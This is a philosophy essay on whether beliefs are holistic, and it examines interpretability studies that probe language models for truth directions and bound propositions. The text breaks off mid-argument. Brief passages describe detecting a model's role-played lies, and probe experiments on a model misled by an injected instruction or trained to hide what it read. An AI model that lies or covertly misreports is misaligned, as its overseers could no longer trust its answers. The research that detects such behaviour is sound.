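Molecularists avoid the problem by holding that a belief's content depends only on a limited cluster of other beliefs. In Block's example, "chase" might mean "try to catch". If so, Sydney's beliefs about trying and catching affect the content of her belief that the dog chased the cat, but her beliefs about elephants do not. Two people can then share the belief about the dog however much they disagree about things outside the cluster. But molecularists have to say which beliefs belong to the cluster, and Fodor and LePore think nobody can do that.

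The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami lets the cluster of beliefs vary with the situation. When a host offers a guest sugar for her coffee, it matters that both believe sugar is sweet, and their other opinions about sugar are irrelevant. This works less well when two people disagree about what they are discussing, because their opinions on it then explain their behaviour.

The objection also assumes that if content depends on all of a person's beliefs, it must change whenever any of them changes. According to *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, holists assume this as often as their critics do. Yen's example of the student shows that the assumption is false. If many different sets of beliefs can produce the same content, the content of Sydney's belief about the beer can depend on everything else she believes and still stay the same after she hears the news about the elephants. A holist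 who says this doesn't need a sharp line between beliefs that matter and beliefs that don't, but does have to say roughly how much a person's beliefs can change before the content does.

### Ludwig's argument from counting beliefs

Ludwig argues that extreme holism contradicts itself. Ordinarily, two of John's beliefs are different only if he could have one without the other. For example, he could believe that there are animals without believing that there are giraffes, since he might never have heard of giraffes. Extreme holists say that John has many different beliefs, but also that a change in any of them changes all the rest. In that case he could not have any one of his beliefs without having all the others, so by the ordinary test he has only one belief.

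Holists often picture beliefs as nodes in a network, each with a content that depends on the others. If we could tell the nodes apart without knowing their contents, John would have many beliefs after all. Ludwig thinks it would be fruitless to try this by giving each state a physical location, as a probe or a brain scan could, because physical types are conceptually independent of psychological types. Two states in different places need not be two different beliefs. He adds that if content belongs to the whole network, there is little point in talking about nodes.

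A holist can also tell John's beliefs apart by the propositions he believes. Ludwig replies that we tell propositions apart by asking whether someone could believe one and not the other, which brings back the original problem. But if propositions are sets of possible worlds, we can tell them apart without mentioning belief. The propositions that there is beer in the fridge and that Paris is in France differ because there are worlds in which only one of them is true. So extreme holists can probably escape the contradiction. They would still have to say that Sydney cannot keep believing that there is beer in the fridge after learning about the elephants, which is reason enough to reject their view.

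### Mrs T

Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, tells the slightly idealised story of Mrs T, who had worked for his family. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her as a young woman. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as before. She eventually forgot what a president does and who George Washington was. A few weeks before she died, she still answered "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what had happened to him, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

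Almost everyone Stich asked said that by then Mrs. T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Yet Stich supposes that only her memory had failed, so the state that once carried the belief could have been intact. If someone had restored her other memories, that state would again have led her to conclude that McKinley was dead. A probe of her brain might have found it as easily as when she was thirty.

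We can't say when Mrs T stopped having the belief. In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich concludes that there was no such moment, and that she had the belief to a smaller and smaller degree. He means that her state became less and less like the one other people express with the same words. He does not mean that she became less confident, since she gave her answer readily to the end. We tend to overlook such degrees because "believes that McKinley was assassinated" has no comparative form, unlike "tall". But "couch" has none either, and we can easily imagine a row of objects that starts with an obvious couch and gets steadily less couch-like.

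On Stich's account, to say that someone believes p is to say that she is in a state similar to the one we would express by saying "p". States can be similar in how they would interact with other states, in what they refer to, and in which other beliefs surround them. The situation determines which of these matters most. Suppose the producers of a quiz show want a question that little Alice can't answer. One suggests asking what E equals in Einstein's equation, and another objects that she knows that E = mc². This objection seems natural, although Alice understands almost no physics. If she had to use the equation to solve a problem, we would be more inclined to say that she doesn't know that E = mc².

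Stich gives Mrs T a similar test. She sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that a red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button, and Stich finds it almost impossible to deny that she does so because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. But she may remember that the words "McKinley was assassinated" are true without having any belief about a killing. A tourist who had memorised a Hungarian sentence, and knew only that it was true, could also choose the correct button if the instructions contained that sentence.

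Stich's evidence is people's reactions to described cases, and he warns that such reactions are unstable. Hewson also reports evidence that the everyday concept of belief is narrower than Stich claims. Still, the reaction to Mrs T's last weeks depends on little theory. She could draw almost no conclusions from what she said, and she could do hardly anything because of it except repeat it.

### Moderate holism

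The case of Mrs T supports a moderate holism. On this view, a person believes that p only if she has enough of an open-ended range of other attitudes that bear on p, and her state has the content p partly because of its connections to them. Usually no single attitude in the range is necessary. "Enough" has no sharp boundary, so a person can have the belief to a greater or lesser degree. She can also gain and lose many other beliefs, inside or outside the range, while the content of her belief that p stays the same.

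Ludwig attributes much the same view to Davidson but calls it molecularism, because it does not make every belief relevant to every other. He also reads Davidson as holding that the system of beliefs around any one belief is indefinitely large. That claim is hard to test, and moderate holists do not need it.

Moderate holism is stronger than the denial of punctate minds. If Mrs T had kept a thousand memories about knitting, her mind would not have been punctate, but she still wouldn't have believed that McKinley was assassinated. To refute moderate holism, a researcher would have to find a state that plays the role of the belief that p, in reasoning and in action, in a system that lacks nearly all of the attitudes bearing on p. Finding the belief in a system with all the usual surrounding attitudes, or all but one, would not be enough.

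## What probes have located in language models

To see whether anyone has come close to refuting moderate holism, we need to know what researchers have found when they report locating something that a language model believes. They may mean any of three things:

- A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false sentences separate. A researcher supplies the sentence "Paris is in France", and her probe outputs "true".
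- A proposition represented in context is one that the model has taken from the text in front of it. The model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", and the researcher recovers from the activations that Greg is the one in Italy.
- A fact stored in the weights is one that the model can use without finding it in the text. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher identifies the weights that make it do so.

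A truth direction has no content of its own. It is like the tick a teacher puts beside a right answer, which looks the same whatever the answer is. In the Paris case, the researcher supplies the proposition, and the probe detects at most whether the model marks it as true. In the Greg case, the researcher learns which proposition the model represents, but not whether the model takes it to be true or treats it as part of a story.

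Of truth directions, propositions represented in context, and stored facts, only a stored fact could be a standing belief like Sydney's, because researchers find the other two by reading activations. Researchers support claims about stored facts mainly by editing the relevant weights and checking how the model's answers change.

### Fitting a truth probe

The example below uses invented values and activations of only two numbers each to show where a probe's coefficients come from. A researcher writes pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differ in as few words as possible, and records the activation at the last token of each sentence.

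| Sentence | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 3) |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−1, −4) |
| Rome is in Italy | true | (1, 3) |
| Rome is in Japan | false | (−3, −2) |

The pairing matters because if all the true sentences were about Paris and all the false ones about Rome, a probe could label every sentence correctly just by detecting which city it mentions.

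The simplest way to fit the coefficients is to subtract the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. The true sentences average (2, 3) and the false ones (−2, −3), so the difference is (4, 6) and the score is 4a₁ + 6a₂. The constant is zero because the point halfway between the two averages is (0, 0). "Paris is in France" then scores 12 + 18 = 30, and "Paris is in Spain" scores −4 − 24 = −28. If "Cairo is in Egypt", which the researcher did not use for fitting, produces (2, 2), it scores 8 + 12 = 20, and the probe classifies it as true.

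The more usual method is logistic regression, in which a program adjusts the coefficients step by step to fit the labels. The two methods often classify sentences about equally well but can find different directions. The difference matters when researchers use a direction to change what the model does.

### Testing on new topics

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs to distinguish true sentences from false ones to predict text well. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", the text may go on to the other planets. So representing whether a sentence is true can help a network trained only to predict the next token.

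To look for such a mark, they compiled 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics they filled in sentences from a table. The row for hydrogen, for example, gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and a number from another row gave the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They got the scientific facts and their opposites from ChatGPT, had two people check them, and dropped 48 that either checker questioned.

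Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a classifier to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one topic. The classifier was a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe. Half of the test sentences were true, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Average accuracy was 71 per cent with activations from OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent with activations from a second model. For OPT-6.7b, the classifier did best on activations from the 20th of 32 layers, where it was right about 81 per cent of the time for cities and companies but only 61 per cent for animals.

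Azaria and Mitchell also asked OPT-6.7b directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, and its answers were right only about 54 per cent of the time. The activations therefore contained information about truth that the model did not use in its answers. Much better models now answer such questions easily, so this gap is specific to the weaker models of 2023. But it does show that a probe can do more than predict the model's answer.

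### The word "not"

Before they proposed the standards for belief described earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). On scientific facts, which were absent from their training data, the classifiers were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated the sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent.

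They tried to repair the classifiers with more training data. They added the affirmative scientific facts themselves, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. The classifiers had now seen the very facts whose negations they would have to judge, and they had seen how "not" works in another topic. Their accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. (Probes that learn without labels, by looking for consistency between a sentence and its negation, did no better, at 50 to 57 per cent.)

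On an even mixture of true and false sentences, an accuracy of 37 per cent is more informative than one of 50 per cent, because reversing the classifier's verdicts would give an accuracy of 63 per cent. So the classifier must be picking up something about negated sentences that tends to lead it to the wrong verdict.

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that matches truth in the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. They compare this to a program that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program then labels a cow on a beach as a camel. For sentences, the feature might be "true and contains no negation". More training data could rule that one out, but Levinstein and Herrmann list others that are harder to exclude, such as "true and easy to verify online", "true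 and commonly believed", or "true or asserted in textbooks".

Researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence. They can use "Tripoli is a city in Libya" but not "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Sentences they can label with confidence tend to be widely believed and easy to check, so adding more of them will not separate truth from these other properties.

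### One direction for many subjects

A few months later, Marks and Tegmark (2023) presented evidence in *The Geometry of Truth* that the negation problem has a remedy. They studied three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model and first worked out where in the network to look.

Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled statements followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". In another run they replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true. They then repeated the Chicago run, but overwrote the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding one from the Toronto run, and let the computation continue. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that activation mattered to the answer. They repeated this across tokens and layers and found three places with a large effect. The activation at the city's name probably represents just Chicago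 or Toronto, and the activation at the end of the prompt already encodes the answer the model is about to give. They looked for truth in the third place, the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

Marks and Tegmark also had to rule out that a probe was merely detecting probable text. Models usually find true sentences about cities more likely than false ones, but the reverse holds for negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated sentences about cities and about Spanish words. They also trained probes on text that was neither true nor false but ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. On some of the sets of true and false sentences, these probes were wrong more often than right.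 So the models must represent something relevant to truth besides how plausible a text is.

In the larger models, probes carried over to very different subjects. A probe trained on sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching sentences with "smaller" was more than 95 per cent accurate on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped, particularly with negation.

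The results also depended on the size of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activations for sentences comparing numbers grouped by superficial features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion model, true and false sentences separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" sentences. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties. If so, the failure of probes on small models doesn't show that much larger ones lack a truth direction.

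### Pushing an activation towards "true"

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the directions their probes found. They shifted activations along those directions and checked whether the model then treated false statements as true.

The prompt was again a list of labelled statements, this time about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", followed by a new one for the model to label. The researchers took a probe direction fitted to statements about another subject, such as cities, and added it to the activation at the end of the new statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements in the probe's training data would give the same probe score as the average activation for true ones.

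They measured the effect by how far the shift closed the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements. As an invented example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.42. The shift has then covered 1.02 of a gap of 1.2, an effect of 0.85. An effect of 0 would mean that the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones.

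In the 13-billion-parameter model, one direction was computed from affirmative and negated sentences about cities by subtracting the average representation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Adding this direction to false statements had an effect of 0.85 towards "TRUE", and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 towards "FALSE". The direction from logistic regression had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that logistic regression looks for the line that best divides the two groups. If an unrelated feature partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the line to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted line may separate the statements very well without giving the direction that the model uses.

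This is good evidence that the located direction helps determine how the model labels statements. But one control result makes it harder to say that the direction represents truth. The direction that separates likely from unlikely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, even though it predicts poorly which statements are true. Marks and Tegmark think this may be because the likely sentences about Spanish words are mostly the true ones, but they list the result among those they cannot explain.

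The experiment also tested only one kind of output, the label the model gives when prompted for one. A person who came to think that "fruta" means "goat" would also translate sentences differently and be puzzled by a menu. Marks and Tegmark did not check whether the shifted model would show comparable changes, and for a holist, the evidence for a belief would have to come from such changes.

### Two directions instead of one

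Marks and Tegmark had shown that training on negated sentences helps, but not why. There might have been a single truth direction that the earlier probes missed, or separate directions for affirmative and negated sentences. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, argue that there are two directions at work in both kinds of sentence. They approximate the activation of a statement as

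activation ≈ m + tG + tpP.

Here m is the average activation for statements with the same topic and form, t is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. G is a general truth direction, and P is a direction whose relation to truth depends on whether the statement is negated. A computer finds the G and P that minimize the formula's errors.

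Extending the invented example shows how this explains the negation failure. Let m be (0, 0), G be (2, 0) and P be (0, 3). True affirmative sentences then average G + P, which is (2, 3), as in the example. True negated sentences average G − P, which is (2, −3), and false negated ones average (−2, 3). The earlier probe, fitted only to affirmative sentences, had the coefficients 4 and 6. If the researcher instead fits a probe to equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the true ones average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the coefficients are 4 and 0.

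| Sentence | Truth | Typical activation | Trained on affirmative only: 4a₁ + 6a₂ | Trained on both: 4a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. It was trained only on affirmative sentences, where G and P always point the same way, so the training data could not distinguish the two. In the example, the probe gives P more weight than G, which reverses its classifications of negated sentences, much as happened with Levinstein and Herrmann's probes.

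The product tp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences with Spain in place of France. So P tracks whether a sentence would be true without its "not". P might therefore stand for the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark had suggested models represent between such things as Beijing and China. A model that uses both directions would represent that Paris and France are associated and, separately, whether the whole sentence is true.

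In LLaMA3-8B, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, a randomly chosen true statement lies further along G than a randomly chosen false one about 98 per cent of the time. G also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations, although the researchers had fitted it only to affirmative and negated English sentences. They found a similar pair of directions in models from Google, Meta and the French company Mistral.

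Their classifier, based on G, was right about 94 per cent of the time on topics left out of its training. But ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated sentences, scored about 95 per cent. So for new topics, most of the improvement on the 2023 results seems to come from the choice of training sentences, and perhaps from better models, rather than from the new method.

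The new method helped more with lies in conversation. Bürger and colleagues gave the model 26 role-playing scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a buyer asks an estate agent whether a house has bugs. The house has a hidden termite problem in one version and none in the other. From 208 replies, the first author picked out by hand 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers, leaving out the other half, which were ambiguous or fitted neither category. The classifier, trained only on simple sentences about topics such as cities and animals, sorted 94 per cent of the selected replies correctly, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression.

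Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions. When they removed both G and P from the activations, another direction still separated true from false sentences about cities, but it did not work for other topics. So a model probably has features that correlate with truth only within a topic, alongside one that applies more widely. Kinds of sentences they did not test, such as conditionals or claims about what someone thinks, could involve further directions.

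### Why a model would mark truth at all

Azaria and Mitchell's argument that truth helps prediction was a conjecture. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues built a very small, one-layer network in which they could watch a truth direction develop. They trained it on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Real text is somewhat like this, since an encyclopedia that is right about one city is probably right about the next. A network that can detect that the first statement in a passage is false can assign a lower probability to the next one being true.

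The network memorised individual facts within a few steps of training, but a line separated true from false statements only much later. People describe finding either stored facts or a truth direction as "locating a belief", but in between these two stages the network clearly had the first without the second. Ravfogel and colleagues also found signs of this pattern in full-sized language models, though the evidence from the small network is more direct.

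On this account, the direction arises because knowing which statements tend to appear together helps the model predict text. These groupings will match the truth as long as the training text is mostly accurate. If the text were full of consistent astrology, the same process could produce a direction that separates what astrologers accept from what they reject.

What truth probes detect is still an open question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), contend that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If they are right, a probe may be responding to whether the model is retrieving something it has learned about Paris, which it could do and still reach a false answer.

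### Who lives where

All these probes need a researcher to supply the sentence. To find out what a model has understood from a passage it has just read, we would have to test one candidate sentence after another with a truth probe.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports early probing experiments on texts that describe the contents of several beakers and then what happens to them. The researchers wrote a sentence for each state a beaker could be in and encoded it with the language model. Their probe compared each encoding with the activations at the words that had introduced the beaker, and chose the state that matched best. This method requires a complete list of possible states, which is feasible for a few beakers but not for most subjects.

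In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) assemble propositions from parts instead of listing them whole. For example, with 100 names and 100 countries (invented numbers), a researcher would need 10,000 probes to have one for each pairing, but only 200 directions to recognise all the names and countries.

The texts describe two people, each of whom has a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The researchers trained a probe for each category that runs over the tokens one by one. The country probe has one direction for each country. At each token it scores every direction and outputs the country with the highest score, or "none" if no score reaches a threshold. To find the direction for Laos, the researchers averaged the activations for texts that mention Laos and subtracted the average over all countries.

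Given the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", these probes find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru. They don't show who lives where, because they would find the same four items in "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in Laos". The model must have some way of recording which name goes with which country, which researchers call binding.

In earlier work, Feng and Steinhardt found that the activation at a name or a country is approximately the sum of two parts. One part represents the word, and the other is a tag that links it to related words in the text. If the text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, then Alice and Laos have matching tags, as do Bob and Peru. When researchers swap Alice's and Bob's tags and change nothing else, the model answers as though Alice lived in Peru.

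Here is an invented case with activations of four numbers, in which the first two represent the word and the last two are the ticket:

| Token | Word | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | (5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Laos | (2, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Bob | (3, 6) | (0, 1) |
| Peru | (1, 7) | (0, 1) |

The match score for two tickets is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Alice and Laos score 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while Bob and Laos score 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so Laos goes with Alice.

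In a real model the tickets don't occupy separate positions in the list. They are spread over thousands of numbers, and Feng and colleagues had to find the directions in which they lie. They did this in three steps:

1. They took a text about two people and moved both names' tickets to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the countries. The tickets no longer distinguished anybody, so when asked where Alice lives, the model could only guess between the two countries.
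2. They considered small changes to the names' activations and to the countries' activations. The probability of the right answer rises above one half only if the two changes amount to matching tickets.
3. They did not try out every pair of changes, but calculated from the network's own equations how much each pair would help, using second derivatives. The few directions that helped most form what they call the binding subspace.

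To check the result, they swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie in this subspace, and the model's answers about the two people swapped too. The swap also worked on texts about three people, although the researchers had found the subspace using texts about two.

The full probe finds the names in the text, then finds the countries, occupations and foods and assigns each to the name whose ticket matches best. It outputs a list of propositions, such as that Alice lives in Laos and that Bob works as a nurse.

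### How far propositional probes generalize

Feng and colleagues trained their probes only on text produced from a fixed template. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the same information as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish. They scored each probe by dividing the number of propositions in both the probe's output and the text by the number in either. For example, if the text contains six propositions and the probe outputs six, five of them correct, there are seven different propositions in all, and the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. On both the stories and the Spanish versions, the probes came within 10 per cent of the score the researchers got by asking the model.

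Asking a model what it has read is easier than probing it, so probes are most interesting where the model's answers are unreliable. Feng and colleagues tested three such situations. In the first, the text contained an instruction designed to mislead the model. In the second, the model had been trained to have a hidden tendency to misreport what it read. The third involved gender stereotypes, which can lead a model to assume that a nurse is a woman when the text implies otherwise. In all three, the propositions that the probes recovered matched the text better than the model's answers did. The model had apparently represented the information correctly but failed to use it in its answer, so the state that the probes located is more than an early stage of the answer.

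*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) offers a different account of how models bind names to attributes, and compares a method based on it with earlier ones on text about stereotypes. Questioning the model directly worked well when the text fitted the stereotype and much worse when it went against it. Feng and colleagues' method was more robust, and the new one did better still when the text went against the stereotype. Two methods that assume different mechanisms can thus both recover the propositions fairly well. This shows that the model contains the information about who has which property, but it does not settle how the model stores it.

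The texts in these experiments are also unusually simple, since nobody in them moves house or changes jobs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports tests on texts about seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, whose contents change. The researchers trained probes to identify from the activations which objects were in which box. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activation at the final token did not encode the state of all the boxes. If a model like this correctly answers a question about one box, it presumably gathers the information from several earlier tokens when asked. In that case, a researcher could not find the model's whole view of the situation in any one place, though there might be a place for each part of it.

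### Decoders that output sentences

Feng and colleagues' probes can output only propositions about where somebody lives, what work they do and what they like to eat. If the text says that Greg used to live in Italy but hated it, the probes cannot output this. Some researchers have therefore turned to decoders that output ordinary sentences.

The decoder is itself a language model. Researchers copy an activation from the model they are studying and insert it into the decoder in place of a word's activation. They train the decoder to answer questions in English about the text or state that the activation came from. The decoder can answer with any sentence, so researchers don't have to list propositions beforehand.

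A decoder that answers in sentences is harder to check than a linear probe. Suppose the studied model has just read "Greg flew home to Rome", and the decoder, given the last activation, writes "Greg lives in Italy". The studied model may have represented that Greg lives in Italy. Or it may have represented only Greg, home and Rome, and the decoder, which has learned where Rome is, supplied the rest. A linear probe is too simple to add facts in this way. To test a decoder, researchers can change the activation, for instance by replacing the part that marks Greg with the part that marks Laura, and see whether the decoder's sentence and the studied model's own answers change together.

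## Whether locating a belief state refutes holism

In 1990, when researchers could train only tiny networks, Ramsey, Stich (who told the story of Mrs T) and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that a certain kind of neural network contains nothing that could be the belief that dogs have fur, or any other single belief. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, then people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no witches. They took no position on whether it does.

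Ramsey and colleagues could not locate single propositions in their networks. Probes now seem to do so in much larger ones. This may count against the earlier argument, but holism is a different thesis from the one Ramsey and colleagues attacked.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues targeted propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are separate, meaningful states, each able to cause behaviour on its own. They think that we all take this for granted in ordinary life. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The story makes sense, so we must think that people can lose beliefs one at a time.

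We also assume that one belief can be active while another is not. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and taken the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We suppose that one of these happened, even if nobody ever finds out which.

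Most earlier computer models of memory fit these assumptions. A "semantic network", for instance, has a separate node for each remembered proposition, with links to the concepts that make it up. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest, or check whether a search of the memory reached that node.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a network without such nodes, called Network A. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, each holding one number. A hidden unit multiplies each of the 16 input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden numbers.

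They gave each sentence a code of 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Some examples:

| Proposition | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 00110000 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 00000011 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 00111111 | 0 (false) |

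The training set consisted of 16 propositions, ten true and six false. A learning algorithm adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

In some sense, then, Network A has stored the information that dogs have fur, but it is hard to say where. If every unit connects to every unit in the next tier, the network has 68 weights and five biases. It uses many of them to judge each sentence, and uses each one for many sentences. No weight or group of weights is specific to the information that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the network relied on its information about dogs when it answered a question about cats.

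Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions and one more, that fish have eggs. In a semantic network, this would have added one node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the added proposition. One could train countless other networks that store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues think that their weights and biases would have nothing in common that could figure in a scientific law. In ordinary psychology, by contrast, we generalise about people who believe that dogs have fur.

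These networks were toy models, as their builders admitted. Critics, including Dennett, doubted that anyone could scale them up to a few thousand propositions, but language models have removed that doubt.

### A hidden code

A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence hard to find, but someone who understood the system well enough could still erase it and leave the others intact. Network A may also keep its propositions separate, using a code that casual inspection doesn't reveal. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, and that the discovery of such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They reply only that the critic has to give some reason to expect one.

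Research on language models may supply the reason. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that such models can have tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it looks the rule up, like a program that finds "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. Conforming to a rule requires only that the system's answers fit it. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform to the rule that cats have pointy ears, and equally to the rule that they have slit pupils. Tacit knowledge lies in between, because the system doesn't look anything up but contains a structure that embodies the rule and causes the answers.

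Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one stored fact. If Budding is right, propositional modularity may be roughly true of language models, and what Ramsey and colleagues found in Network A doesn't hold for neural networks in general.

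### Patterns and dispositions

Ramsey and colleagues also discuss a proposal that anticipates truth probes. They report that when Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12). Each sentence produces its own pattern of values, so several people had suggested that the pattern is the network's belief. A truth probe reads the same kind of pattern in a much larger network.

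They reply that the pattern doesn't last, while a belief can. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it today until now. They add that a network has at most one pattern at a time, whereas a person has an enormous number of beliefs.

The claim that a network has only one activation pattern at a time doesn't apply to language models, which compute an activation for every token at every layer. Feng and colleagues decoded several propositions from a single text. But activations in language models are also short-lived, so an activation could at most be what Chalmers calls a judgment, not a lasting belief.

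This does not settle the dispute about holism, because judgments have content just as beliefs do. Holists think nobody could judge that kangaroos are marsupials without having many other attitudes. Someone who thinks probes refute holism can say that the located state is a judgment whose content does not depend on other attitudes.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested an alternative, roughly that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) even when nobody is asking it about dogs. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such a disposition lasts, but they deny that it can play a causal role on one occasion and not on another, as Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can. Because all the network's dispositions depend on the same weights, Ramsey and colleagues see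 no way to isolate one disposition as the cause of an answer.

This reply seems too quick. A sugar cube is soluble and brittle, and both dispositions depend on how its molecules hold together. When the cube dissolves in tea, we still know that its solubility was at work. Similarly, when a network produces a pattern, its disposition to produce that pattern was at work.

In Network A this doesn't help much, because the network answers each sentence in one pass and never infers one proposition from another. A language model produces many activations on the way to an answer. Suppose such a model played Clouseau and concluded that the butler was lying. A researcher could check whether an activation representing the hotel as closed had occurred, overwrite it, and see whether the model still reached the conclusion. If it did, but failed to after a similar change to the activation about the train,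 then it had relied on the train. Real models may not represent the two separately enough for this test to work, but it still makes sense to ask which one the model relied on.

### Separate vehicles and independent contents

Suppose probes confirm propositional modularity by showing that a language model has a separate state for each thing it takes to be true. Ramsey and colleagues say explicitly that this would be compatible with holism. They claim that Henry can acquire or lose one belief at a time, but they do not deny that having the belief may presuppose "a substantial network of related beliefs". Somebody who knew nothing about cars, keys or refrigerators could not come to believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator. But Henry has the relevant background, so he can forget where the keys are and keep all his other beliefs.

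Two claims therefore need separate support. The first is that each belief has its own vehicle, which can have effects and be removed independently of the others. The second is that each belief has its content independently of the others. Moderate holists reject only the second claim. They can accept that Henry loses a single belief, since most beliefs are not individually necessary for having any other.

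Contents could also be independent even if their vehicles are not separate. Some programs compress a folder of documents into one file, so that adding a letter to the folder changes much of the file and no part of the file contains the letter alone. Yet the letter would mean the same if it were the only document in the folder. Ramsey and colleagues describe Network A as storing its information "holistically", and it does, in the same way as the compressed file. But that gives us no reason to think that the content of what it stores about dogs depends on what it stores about fish. So if Network A's design were typical, that would not support Davidson, any more than finding separate states would refute him.

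### From reading a state to owning a content

To refute holism, one therefore has to get from the location of a state to the independence of its content. The most natural argument goes as follows:

1. If content holism is true, a state has its content only because of its relations to many other contentful states.
2. A probe reads a state's content from that state alone.
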